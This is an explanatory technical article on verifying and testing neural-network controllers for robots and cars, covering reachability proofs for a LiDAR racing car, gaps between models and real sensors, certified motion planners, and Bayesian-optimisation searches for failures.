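Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks on a model of the car by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each step without a crash earned 10 points, and a crash lost 100. Outside the turns, each step also carried a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the steering angle in degrees, so full steering on a straight lost 11.25 points, more than the 10 earned for the step. The penalty favours smooth steering, which is also easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train a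 second network to predict how much reward a command will lead to, and TD3 trains two of these to make learning more stable. With each algorithm, they trained three controllers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three with two hidden layers of 128. All twelve used 21 of the LiDAR's rays.

### Equations for the car and its sensor

The model treats the car as a bicycle with a steerable front wheel. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues fitted to the real car, the equations are

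$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v),\qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{0.45},$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position in metres, $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading and $\delta$ the steering angle. At top speed and full steering, the heading changes by 82 degrees per second. A right-angled turn takes just over a second, or about 11 commands, so a few bad commands near the corner can be enough for a crash.

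The equations leave out the slip angle, the angle between the directions in which the car points and moves, because most verification tools could not handle the arctangent in its formula. The slip angle is 7.6 degrees at full steering, according to the formula. Ivanov and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

The LiDAR needs equations too. If the car is at distance $d$ from a wall, a ray at an angle $\varphi$ to the shortest line to that wall travels $d/\cos\varphi$ before it hits. In the middle of the corridor, $d$ is 0.75 m. A ray at 80 degrees travels 4.32 m and a ray at 81 degrees travels 4.79 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading makes the reading uncertain by nearly half a metre. For a ray that points straight at the wall, a one-degree change in heading changes the reading by a tenth of a millimetre.

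Near a corner, the tool must also work out which of up to four walls each ray hits. If a ray could hit either of two walls from different points of the computed set, the tool must follow both cases separately, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. The racing car's LiDAR turns with the car. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) had already modelled a robot that steers by LiDAR, but Ivanov and colleagues point out that the robot's LiDAR keeps the same orientation.

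In this model, every ray comes back. A wall within 5 m always appears at its correct distance, and a reading of 5 m means there is no wall within that range.

### Turning the network into a differential equation

The proofs used Verisig, a tool that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, had developed for networks with smooth neurons. Where a ReLU neuron replaces a negative total with zero, each neuron in the racing controllers turns its total $s$ into $\tanh(s)$, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Verisig treats this output as the end point of a motion. It introduces an artificial time $\tau$ that runs from 0 to 1, and uses the fact that $g(\tau) = \tanh(\tau s)$ satisfies

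$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = s\,(1 - g^2), \qquad g(0) = 0.$$

At $\tau = 1$, $g$ equals $\tanh(s)$, the neuron's output. For example, if $s$ is 1, $g$ starts at 0, rises at a rate of 1 at first and then more slowly, and ends at 0.76.

Verisig computes all the neurons in a layer simultaneously. When $\tau$ reaches 1, it uses their outputs to compute the totals for the next layer, resets $g$ and $\tau$ to zero and starts again. The last layer gives the steering angle, and the car's equations then describe its motion for a tenth of a second. The network and car together form a hybrid system, which an existing solver, Flow\*, can analyse by enclosing the reachable set in Taylor models. The translation adds no error, because the differential equation reproduces each neuron exactly. Only Flow\*'s enclosure of the solutions introduces over-approximation.

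Ivanov and colleagues chose Verisig for the racing car because they could not express the LiDAR model in the other tools available at the time.

### What the proofs cost

The researchers cut the 20 cm start range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each piece separately. If that failed, they tried 100 pieces of 0.2 cm and then 200 pieces of 0.1 cm, and they gave up on a controller if the smallest pieces took more than ten hours. They proved ten of the twelve controllers safe and reached no verdict on the other two.

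A single piece took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. Multiplying by the number of pieces gives 53 to 466 hours of processor time per controller for 7 seconds of driving, not counting failed attempts with larger pieces. The pieces are independent, so a machine with many cores can work on them at the same time.

The network accounted for only 8% to 20% of the time in the successful proofs. Most of the time went to the car and especially the LiDAR model, so a faster method for networks alone would have saved little. Verification became harder with more LiDAR rays. With 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, Verisig completed 98 of 100 pieces, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours. Verisig did not finish verifying the larger 41-ray network or either of the 61-ray networks.

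Using only 21 of the 1,081 rays leaves no gap in the proof, because the network on the real car also uses 21. But it may make the controller more fragile, since losing five rays removes about a quarter of the network's input, compared with less than half a per cent of a full scan.

### What the car did

The physical corridor had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When such a surface deflects a laser ray, the reading looks as if there were no wall in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues drove each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. The 240 runs totalled 28 minutes of driving.

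The table combines proofs from the 2020 paper with run counts from its preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), *Case Study*. Combining them assumes that each label refers to the same network in both versions. The preprint had proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers.

| Controller | Pieces in the proof | Processor time | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
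|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 115 h | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 63 h | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | not proved | – | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 466 h | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 453 h | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | not proved | – | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
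| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 53 h | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 90 h | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 96 h | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 255 h | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 235 h | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 151 h | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The ten controllers with a proof crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered, and in 32 of 100 with the corridor unchanged. In the unchanged corridor, the first controller in the table, which has a proof, crashed every time, while the third, which has no proof, crashed only twice. The counts may understate the failures, because a run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall, whereas the specification requires a distance of 30 cm.

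The two controllers without a proof were safe in 19 of their 20 covered runs, slightly better than the rest, so verification did not identify the safer controllers. These runs therefore don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. They suggest only that the model is roughly right as long as the rays return.

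Controllers that were easier to verify were safe more often in the unchanged corridor, but the training algorithm explains this pattern at least as well as ease of verification does. The seven controllers that needed only 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 56 of 70 runs, and the three that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues see the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may be oversensitive to its inputs. But six of the seven controllers were trained with TD3, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only two of its ten runs.

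### Sound proofs, false premises

The proofs could still be correct despite the crashes. Each proof shows that the car stays at least 30 cm from the walls if it starts in the permitted range, moves according to the equations and receives $d/\cos\varphi$ from every ray. Unless the software has a bug, a crash means that one of these conditions did not hold in that run.

The evidence suggests that missing rays caused the crashes. Scans from runs that ended in a crash had rays missing, even in the covered corridor. Ivanov and colleagues then deleted five rays at random around the turn in the simulator. Four controllers tested this way stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. On the real car in the unchanged corridor, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, but adding this one kind of fault reproduced the difference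 between the fragile controllers and the robust ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* has since used a similar fault, with three or five rays missing, to test a runtime monitor on one of the DDPG controllers in simulation.

The 30 cm in the specification can absorb small errors in the car's position, but not every error in the model. A missing ray changes a reading from, say, 0.75 m to 5 m, and the proof puts no limit on what the network does with such a scan.

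Random testing in the same simulator would have had the same blind spot, because every simulated ray comes back.

### Widening the model

One remedy is to include the fault in the model. If up to five of the 21 rays may be missing at any step, there are 27,896 possible patterns per step. A tool can avoid listing them by allowing each reading to lie anywhere between the true distance and 5 m, but this also allows all the rays to be missing all the time. In that case, a network without memory would return the same command everywhere. No single command takes the car both along a straight and round a corner, so the proof would fail for every such network. A useful fault model has to limit how many rays can be missing, where, and for how long, and those limits have to come from measurements.

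Even a realistic fault model wouldn't have led to proofs for the four controllers in the simulation, because they crash when rays are missing. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that withstood the fault.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same type of car, but here the neural network only estimates where the car is relative to its intended path. A filter refines the estimate, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right. The proof adds an error to the car's true position, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, and uses recorded runs to bound this error. It doesn't model the LiDAR.

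To find an error bound that will hold for a new run with 95% probability, one can take the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and choose the 951st smallest of these. Geng and colleagues refine this by dividing the corridor into as many as nine regions with a separate bound for each, because most of the error occurs near the corner. Bounds from runs with the corridor's surfaces covered would not apply if the covers were removed.

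The bounds make the proof looser and slower. In the best result, the computed set comes within 21 cm of a wall during 5 seconds of driving. This would violate the earlier study's 30 cm limit, although the controller and start area are different. Most verification times exceed 200 hours, partly because the steering rule makes the tool follow a left turn and a right turn separately whenever the estimated error could be positive or negative. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. With at most 25 branches per step, the proof took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm. Raising the limit to 50 increased the time to 74 hours and the distance to 20 cm, while a limit of 500 took 336 hours and guaranteed only 21 cm.

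They also tested the method on camera images, using a simulated car that has to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred pictures. With seven regions instead of two, the computed sets were less than half as wide in total, but verification took 256 hours instead of 116. Both cases were simulated, so the bounds describe simulated sensors. Testing a real car would require recording the scans or images together with the car's true position, measured by a separate and more accurate method.

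In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues extend the racing-car proof to longer tracks. They train a separate controller for each of five track segments: a straight, a left turn, a right turn and a sharp turn in each direction. For each segment, they prove that a car entering through a given region leaves through another without crashing. They also prove that every exit region leads safely into the entry region of whichever segment comes next. The proof therefore covers any sequence of these segments, and errors do not build up from one to the next. However, it applies to a simulation model of the car and does not establish whether a real LiDAR would produce the scans that the model predicts.

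### Checking the model against the machine

Conformance testing compares a machine's recorded behaviour with the model's predictions. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) shows how such a comparison can carry a result over to the machine. If the real car is never further than $\Delta$ from the modelled car at the same moment, then

$$\rho_{\text{real}} \ge \rho_{\text{model}} - \Delta,$$

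where $\rho$ is the robustness value, measured as a distance. A modelled car that stays 50 cm from the walls has a robustness value of at least 20 cm under the 30 cm rule. If the real car strays from the modelled path by at most 15 cm, it still satisfies the rule with 5 cm to spare.

$\Delta$ is hard to find. One can calculate it from the largest factor by which each part of the control loop can amplify an error, but the resulting bound grows with time. If the model is off by 1 mm at each step and the loop amplifies existing errors by 5%, the bound reaches 59 cm after the 70 steps of a racing-car run. The LiDAR has no finite factor, because a reading jumps when a ray passes the inner corner and hits a wall further away. The bound stops growing if the controller makes the effects of past disturbances die out, but then somebody has to prove that it does.

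The alternative is to estimate $\Delta$ from pairs of runs, one in the model and one on the machine, with the same random disturbances in both. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* notes that this is possible between two simulators but not necessarily with a real robot, where nobody can replay the same disturbances. A more basic objection is that anyone with enough runs of the real car to estimate $\Delta$ can use them to estimate directly how often the car violates the specification. The later section on a Segway simulator and a walking robot covers statistical bounds of this type.

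Checking the sensor model separately avoids part of this problem. The formula $d/\cos\varphi$ doesn't involve the controller, so a tester can push the car along the corridor by hand, record scans at known positions and compare them with the formula. No crash is possible, and the recordings remain useful after the network is retrained. In the unchanged corridor, such a test could have revealed the missing rays before the first run, though it would cover only the surfaces and lighting present that day.

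Sometimes the mismatch is visible without any hardware. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a modelled car on a single motorway lane never collides, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. When they applied the model to a neural network controller, they found that the specification they had been given was inconsistent with the simulator that came with it. While trying to repair the inconsistencies, they found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the environment intended for training the controller.

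## Motion planners with millions of neurons: proving safety for one small part

The racing-car controllers had at most 256 hidden neurons, and some of their proofs still took more than 400 hours of processor time. Many newer robots use far larger networks to plan their paths. A generative motion planner is a neural network that proposes a path to a goal, often by gradually turning random numbers into a path, and it can take a camera image or a written instruction as input. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) says that reachability proofs are limited to controllers with a few hundred neurons. It calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable and verifies a much smaller network instead.

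### A large network plans, a small one steers

The SaGe-MP method begins by sampling one plan from the large planner network. The plan is a list of points, one for each time step. After that, the network has no further influence on the motion.

A second network, the tracking controller, drives the robot along the planned points. At each step it receives the differences between the robot's state and the next few points, and returns a command. It doesn't interpret images or choose a route, so it can be tiny. Nath and colleagues used at most 100 neurons, and in most experiments two hidden layers of 8 neurons each.

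The proof then bounds how far the robot can stray from the plan. Suppose the tracker halves the distance to the plan at each step and wind then adds at most 5 cm. A robot that starts up to 40 cm away is at most 25 cm away after one step, 17.5 cm after two and 13.75 cm after three, and the bound approaches 10 cm. If the plan's distance from the obstacles is greater than the bound at every step, no permitted start or wind can cause a collision.

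Real robots are nonlinear, so the bound depends on the plan and the tool has to recalculate it for each one. Nath and colleagues chain 100 time steps into one formula, whose inputs are the start state and the disturbance at every step. With a 16-neuron tracker, the formula contains 1,600 hidden neurons. The program auto_LiRPA encloses each state variable at each step between two linear functions of the inputs, whose extreme values give a box for that step. Treating all the steps together reduces the wrapping effect but takes more computation. The plan passes if every box is free of obstacles and the last box lies inside the goal region.

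Larger trackers followed the expert's paths more accurately in tests, but the computed sets grew. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

Always following one proven plan would lose the planner's variety, such as its ability to pass either above or below an obstacle. Nath and colleagues therefore draw many plans, discard those that fail the proof, and store the rest in a library. When the robot is running, the planner generates a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. If each draw has a probability $p$ of being close enough to the new plan, $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ draws give a good match with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $p = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, this takes 30 draws. The formula assumes that there are no disturbances and that every plan close to the new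 one would also pass the proof.

### Minutes of computing for seconds of motion

The table shows computing times on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. "Learned" means that a network trained to imitate the physics replaced the equations, so the proof applies to that network's predictions.

| Simulated robot | State variables | Physics | Hidden layers × neurons in tracker | Motion covered | Computing time |
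|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 4 | equations | 2 × 8 | 10 s | 101 s |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | learned | 2 × 8 | 10 s | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | equations | 2 × 8 | 5 s | 123 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | learned | 2 × 16 | 5 s | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | equations | 2 × 8 | 5 s | 2,153 s |

The two times for the planar quadcopter are not directly comparable, because the proof with learned physics covered starts within 5 cm of the planned position instead of 15 cm, and disturbances 25 times smaller. In three dimensions, the starting position could vary by 10 cm in each direction, but the speed and tilt had to be exactly as planned.

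To see what the library adds, Nath and colleagues also ran plans that they had not verified. Of 126 plans from a diffusion planner for the planar quadcopter, 78.5% were safe when executed without feedback and 94.4% when the tracker followed them. Flow matching, a related technique, moves random numbers towards a plan along a learned flow. Of 108 plans from a flow-matching planner, 68.5% were safe without feedback and 81.5% with the tracker. When a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, planned for the wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 tracked runs were safe. The certified plans were safe from every start in the same sets.

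The method reaches that 100% by discarding every plan it can't prove safe. If 16% of plans work, it takes about six draws on average to find one that works in a single run, and probably more to find one that passes for every start. If the planner never proposes a provable plan, the library stays empty.

The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for a physical wheeled robot from a photograph and a written instruction. In one demonstration the robot drove to a goal around items of food and drink, and in another it had to drive over a burger while avoiding the other items. The robot stayed inside the computed boxes, but two demonstrations are too few to test whether the assumed disturbance bounds hold.

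Nath and colleagues also compared the proof with random testing. For one quadcopter plan, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle straight away. Because the boxes are over-approximations, this overlap does not certify that a collision is possible, although Nath and colleagues write that it does. Only the seven simulated collisions prove that the plan can fail.

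### What the certificate covers

Each certificate covers one tracker following one plan. It proves that the modelled robot, from any start in the given set and under any disturbance within the given bounds, avoids the obstacles at every time step and ends in the goal region. The steps are 0.05 or 0.1 seconds apart, and the proof doesn't cover the motion between them. It also assumes that the obstacle map is correct and that the tracker receives the robot's exact state.

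The certificate does not cover the planner's next proposal, which may lead straight into a wall. This is harmless in a scene with a finished library, because the robot follows a stored plan. In a new scene, somebody has to draw new plans from the planner and verify them. If only the obstacles have moved, the program can check the stored boxes against the new map in about 0.12 seconds, but it may find that no stored plan is still safe.

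The proof also does not establish that a plan is sensible, since a slow detour passes if it is safe and reaches the goal region in time.

### How far verification reaches into large networks

The limit of a few hundred neurons applies to networks in a control loop. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that modern verifiers don't naturally handle continuous motion, but do scale to large networks when they check a single pass. For example, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, analysed a network with 2,304 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They let every weight in one layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's range and proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images. Even in a control loop, verification time doesn't depend only on the number of neurons. CORA verified the ARCH quadrotor, whose controller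 has 192 neurons, in 33 seconds, while the three-dimensional quadcopter with its 16-neuron tracker took 36 minutes on a different task.

Formal verification is still far from being able to handle today's robot policies. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction directly into commands. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, has 7 billion parameters. Tumlin and colleagues list convolutional, recurrent and graph networks among the types their tool supports, but not transformers. Manganaris and colleagues describe work on verifying transformers and diffusion models as initial efforts.

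Large motion planners are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. Transformers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, which loosens the bounds, and diffusion policies pass their output through a large network many times. Cameras add to the difficulty because a closed-loop proof needs a model of how each movement changes the image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a learned, deterministic model for this. Its test cases are a braking car in a simulator and three small control problems, including CartPole.

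Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, tried to bound how much a robot arm's commands change when its camera shifts by up to 1 mm and 1 degree along each axis. They found it intractable to pass a set of images through the whole policy, so they froze the 18-layer image network, compressed its output to 32 numbers and passed sets only through the small flow-matching network that follows. They also had to replace some of that network's standard components with ones that are easier to bound. During training they penalised wide output sets, as in the ARCH navigation benchmark.

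Even then, the computed output set was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that a deliberate search could find. With the other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. Huang and colleagues therefore relied on sampling for their main result. They simulated one random camera shift for each of 200 starting situations and recorded the largest change in any command. By ranking these values, as Geng and colleagues did with the racing car's errors, they obtained a bound that holds for a new situation and shift with 99% probability. For putting a bowl in a drawer, training on sets lowered the median bound from 0.191 to 0.111 in the policy's command units. However, the modified policy reached a success rate of 85% on only three of ten tasks, and on only one without the set training.

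*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects a vision-language-action policy, without analysing its network, against an attacker who places a misleading printed patch in the camera's view. It uses a set of masks chosen so that every patch up to a given size is hidden by at least one of them. The policy computes a command with one mask applied, then again with each possible second mask added. The robot executes the first command if no second mask changes it by more than a calibrated amount. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the executed command is close to one that the attacker could not have influenced.

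The policy can be any size, but it has to run many times for each decision. With ten masks, the method needs up to 111 runs, although it can often stop early. The certificate also covers only bounded changes in the image. To prove that the task succeeds, Lu and colleagues also assume that the policy would succeed with the masks in place.

### No formula for "safely"

Both methods compare a policy with itself under slightly different conditions, so nobody has to define safe behaviour. But a policy that drops the cup every time, wherever the camera is, would pass such a test.

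Proving that the robot will "pick up the cup safely" requires a formal specification of "safely", and no agreed one exists. Signal temporal logic can express rules such as "the cup never tilts by more than 20 degrees" or "the grip never exceeds 15 newtons", but somebody has to choose the quantities and the limits. A full cup of hot tea needs different limits from an empty one, and a cup beside a child's hand needs others. The rules also refer to the cup's position. If a neural network estimates this from an image, the proof depends on that estimate being accurate.

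Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have developed logics for abstract or geometrically complicated concepts, but have rarely applied them to learned robot policies. In the burger demonstration, Gemini received the instruction in words, but the proof needs regions with coordinates, which somebody still has to mark by hand. If that person marked a sandwich as the burger, the proof could be valid even though the robot would drive over the wrong item.

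### Smaller proofs or weaker guarantees

One response is to prove only what can be stated precisely, and to build the robot so that a small component handles it. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use a large model to interpret images and instructions and pass a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety network with two layers of 32 neurons. The safety network also reads simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the final action. A rule might forbid driving forwards when the distance ahead is below 30 cm. The verifier checks such rules for every combination of numbers that the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. One analysis therefore covers all the large model's outputs, whereas SaGe-MP has to verify each plan separately.

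Where the verifier can't certify the small network, a runtime monitor checks its actions and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in any of their simulated environments, and they transferred the indoor navigation policy to a physical robot without retraining.

The rules concern single actions, so someone still has to show that obeying them prevents collisions, including that the robot can stop within 30 cm. A missing laser return would make this network fail as easily as it did the racing car's. The certificate only limits, with a chosen confidence, the share of the certified input space in which the network breaks a rule. If that share is 0.1% but includes the inputs from a doorway that the robot uses all day, the network could break a rule in far more than 0.1% of its actions.

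*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* argues for relaxing the guarantee instead. It considers proofs for every possible situation impractical for robots that work in varied surroundings, and proposes proving that the failure rate is below a stated threshold. If $f(x)$ is 1 for a run $x$ that fails and 0 for a safe one, the aim is to show that

$$E[f(x)] < \theta,$$

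where the average is over runs as they occur in use and $\theta$ is the threshold. This eases the problem of specification, because a person watching a run can decide whether the robot handled the cup safely without writing a formula.

Whether testing is feasible depends heavily on the threshold. The proposal's example threshold for robots that handle objects is $10^{-4}$ per item. By the $3/N$ rule, demonstrating this takes 30,000 items without a failure, or 83 hours at ten seconds each, which is possible on a physical robot. Its example for aircraft is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, which would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

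For such cases, the proposal uses formal verification for the situations it can handle and statistics for the rest. Suppose a proof covers 99% of the situations a robot meets, and testers draw runs only from the other 1%. Showing an overall failure rate below one in a million then takes 30,000 runs without a failure instead of three million. This result depends on the accuracy of both the 99% figure and the model behind the proof.

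If the tests are simulated, the bound must also account for errors in the models of the robot and its surroundings. A simulator that misses a type of failure occurring once in 100,000 runs can't support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million, however many runs it performs. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* lists ways to estimate these errors but describes the problem as unsolved.

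Nath and colleagues object to statistical guarantees because conditions change. Huang and colleagues' bound, for example, holds only if new situations resemble the 200 used for calibration, and a robot's own actions can lead it into different ones. A proof about a tracker holds regardless of how often each situation occurs, but only if disturbances stay within certain bounds. Nath and colleagues assume that these bounds are known and suggest estimating them from data where they are not, which brings statistical uncertainty back into the proof.

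## Simulated arms and cars: how Bayesian optimisation searches for failures

Bayesian optimisation can test a network of any size, because it needs only a simulator and the robustness value of each run. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues used it to look for failures in a simulated robot arm and two simulated cars. The tasks are simple by current standards, but they explain each part of the method and prove a theorem under which a search that finds no failures counts as verification.

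### A model of the scores

The search program chooses environment parameters, simulates a run, scores it and updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters. It then uses the model to choose the parameters for the next run, and repeats the process.

The model is a Gaussian process. For any parameter setting $w$, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. Both depend on a kernel, a formula for how closely the scores at two settings should resemble each other. A common kernel is

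$$k(w,w') = \exp\left(-\frac{(w-w')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

It equals 1 if the two settings are identical, and is close to zero if they are several lengths $\ell$ apart. After $n$ runs with scores $y_n$, the predicted score $m_n$ and the variance $s_n^2$ are

$$m_n(w) = k_n(w)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$s_n^2(w) = k(w,w) - k_n(w)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(w)^{T}.$$

Here $k_n(w)$ lists the kernel values between $w$ and each setting already tried, $K_n$ is the table of kernel values between those settings, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of any noise in the scores, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores so far. After a single noise-free run with score $y_1$ at $w_1$, the formulas reduce to $m_1(w) = k(w,w_1)\,y_1$ and $s_1^2(w) = 1 - k(w,w_1)^2$. The model therefore predicts exactly $y_1$ at $w_1$, and far from $w_1$ it predicts zero with a standard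 deviation of 1, as it did before the run.

An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a choice. Ghosh and colleagues use the lower confidence bound, which selects

$$w_{n+1} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{w}\; m_n(w) - \sqrt{\beta}\; s_n(w).$$

If $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2, the program picks the setting where the prediction minus two standard deviations is lowest. This value is low where the model predicts a failure and where there have been no runs nearby. With a larger $\beta$, the program tries more unexplored settings.

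### Three runs by hand

Suppose a simulated drone flies along a wall and a gust hits it $w$ seconds after take-off. The score is the drone's smallest distance from the wall in metres, minus the required 1 m. To keep the arithmetic short, the gust can come only at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. The length $\ell$ is 1 second, $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2 and there is no noise. In the first run the gust comes at 1 second, and the score is 0.8.

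| Gust at | Prediction after run 1 | Lower bound | Prediction after run 2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.49 ± 0.80 | −1.10 | 0.48 ± 0.80 | −1.11 |
| 1 s | 0.80 (known) | 0.80 | 0.80 (known) | 0.80 |
| 2 s | 0.49 ± 0.80 | −1.10 | 0.55 ± 0.78 | −1.02 |
| 3 s | 0.11 ± 0.99 | −1.87 | 0.41 ± 0.78 | **−1.16** |
| 4 s | 0.01 ± 1.00 | **−1.99** | 0.50 (known) | 0.50 |

For a gust at 2 seconds, the kernel value is $\exp(-1/2) = 0.6065$, so the prediction is 0.6065 × 0.8 = 0.49 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - 0.6065^2} = 0.80$. The lower bound is lowest at 4 seconds, the setting furthest from the first run, so the second run uses that setting and scores 0.5.

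The lowest bound is now at 3 seconds. The model's uncertainty is slightly higher for a gust at 0 seconds, but its prediction is lower at 3 seconds because the run at 4 seconds scored worse than the run at 1 second. In the third run, the drone comes within 80 cm of the wall and scores −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. Picking from the five settings at random would also take three runs on average. Bayesian optimisation can save runs only when there are many more settings.

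### One model for each condition

The kernel above assumes that the score changes smoothly with the parameters. Logical specifications often break this assumption, because the min and max in the robustness value can create a kink in the graph wherever the values being compared cross.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each condition and combine the lower bounds using the same min and max as the specification. For the rule "the battery is not low, or the drone is below 3 m", one model predicts the battery margin and another the height margin, and the larger of their two lower bounds is a lower bound for the whole rule. This works because increasing either margin can never reduce the combined score. Fitting separate models also extracts more information from each run. In run B of the first section, the overall score of −0.02 reflects only the battery, but the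 height model also uses the fact that the drone was 0.4 m too high.

The idea was tested on a toy problem with no robot, which was to minimise $\max(\sin w + 0.65,\ \cos w + 0.65)$ for $w$ between 0 and 10. The minimum is −0.057 and lies exactly on a kink. The function is negative over only 1.6% of the range. Each search started from five random samples. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search converged to the minimum in about 5 iterations in all 15 repeats. With one model for the combined function, it took more than 35 iterations and failed to converge to the minimum in 5 of the repeats. In one example, the true minimum lay outside the single model's 95% confidence interval, which means the model gave the correct value a very low probability.

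Separate models don't remove every kink. A condition such as "stay 1 m away from every tree" depends on the closest approach during the run, and a small change in the wind can make a different tree the closest. Separate models also don't solve the problem of units, because the combined bound still compares a fraction of battery charge with a height in metres.

### An arm, a hill and a braking car

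The first learned controller moved a simulated two-dimensional arm, called the reacher, towards a target. Ghosh and colleagues trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They varied six environment parameters, two for the target's position and four for small disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. A run was safe if the arm reached the target or avoided unnecessary rotation, so a counterexample had to violate both conditions.

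Each search ran for 200 iterations, with ten repeats. Searches with separate models consistently found more counterexamples than searches with a single model or 200 random runs, and random testing found none in three of the ten repeats. The worst score found averaged −0.128 with separate models and −0.121 with a single model, so using separate models made only a small difference to the severity of the worst failure.

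The number of counterexamples overstates how useful this kind of search is. Once the search has found a failure, the lower confidence bound tends to direct further runs to similar settings, so fifty counterexamples may all show the same fault. An engineer repairing the controller needs the first counterexample quickly, and then failures of other kinds.

In the mountain car task, which Geng and colleagues also used in their camera test, a car has to climb out of a valley. Ghosh and colleagues varied the car's starting position and speed, its maximum speed and power, and the goal's position. The specification required the car either to reach the goal quickly, or to stay near its starting place and keep its speed within bounds. They tested one controller trained with PPO and one trained with DDPG, which was also used to train some of the racing-car controllers. Searches with separate models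 again found far more counterexamples than the alternatives. For the PPO controller, a search with a single model found fewer counterexamples than random testing, because a misleading model keeps directing the search to the wrong places.

The reported worst scores don't entirely fit this account. They average −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with a single model and −0.04 with random testing. By this measure the single model easily beats random testing, although Ghosh and colleagues cite the figures as further evidence that the single model fails. One of the numbers may be a misprint.

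In the third case, a car approaches an obstacle 5 m away at 3 m/s, and a simple linear formula sets its braking instead of a learned controller. At each of 100 time steps, the measured position of the obstacle can be anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m, which gives 100 environment parameters. In ten repeats of 250 runs, Bayesian optimisation on all 100 parameters found the most counterexamples on average, and random testing found the fewest. The worst overshoot averaged 1.4 cm for Bayesian optimisation and 0.7 cm for random testing.

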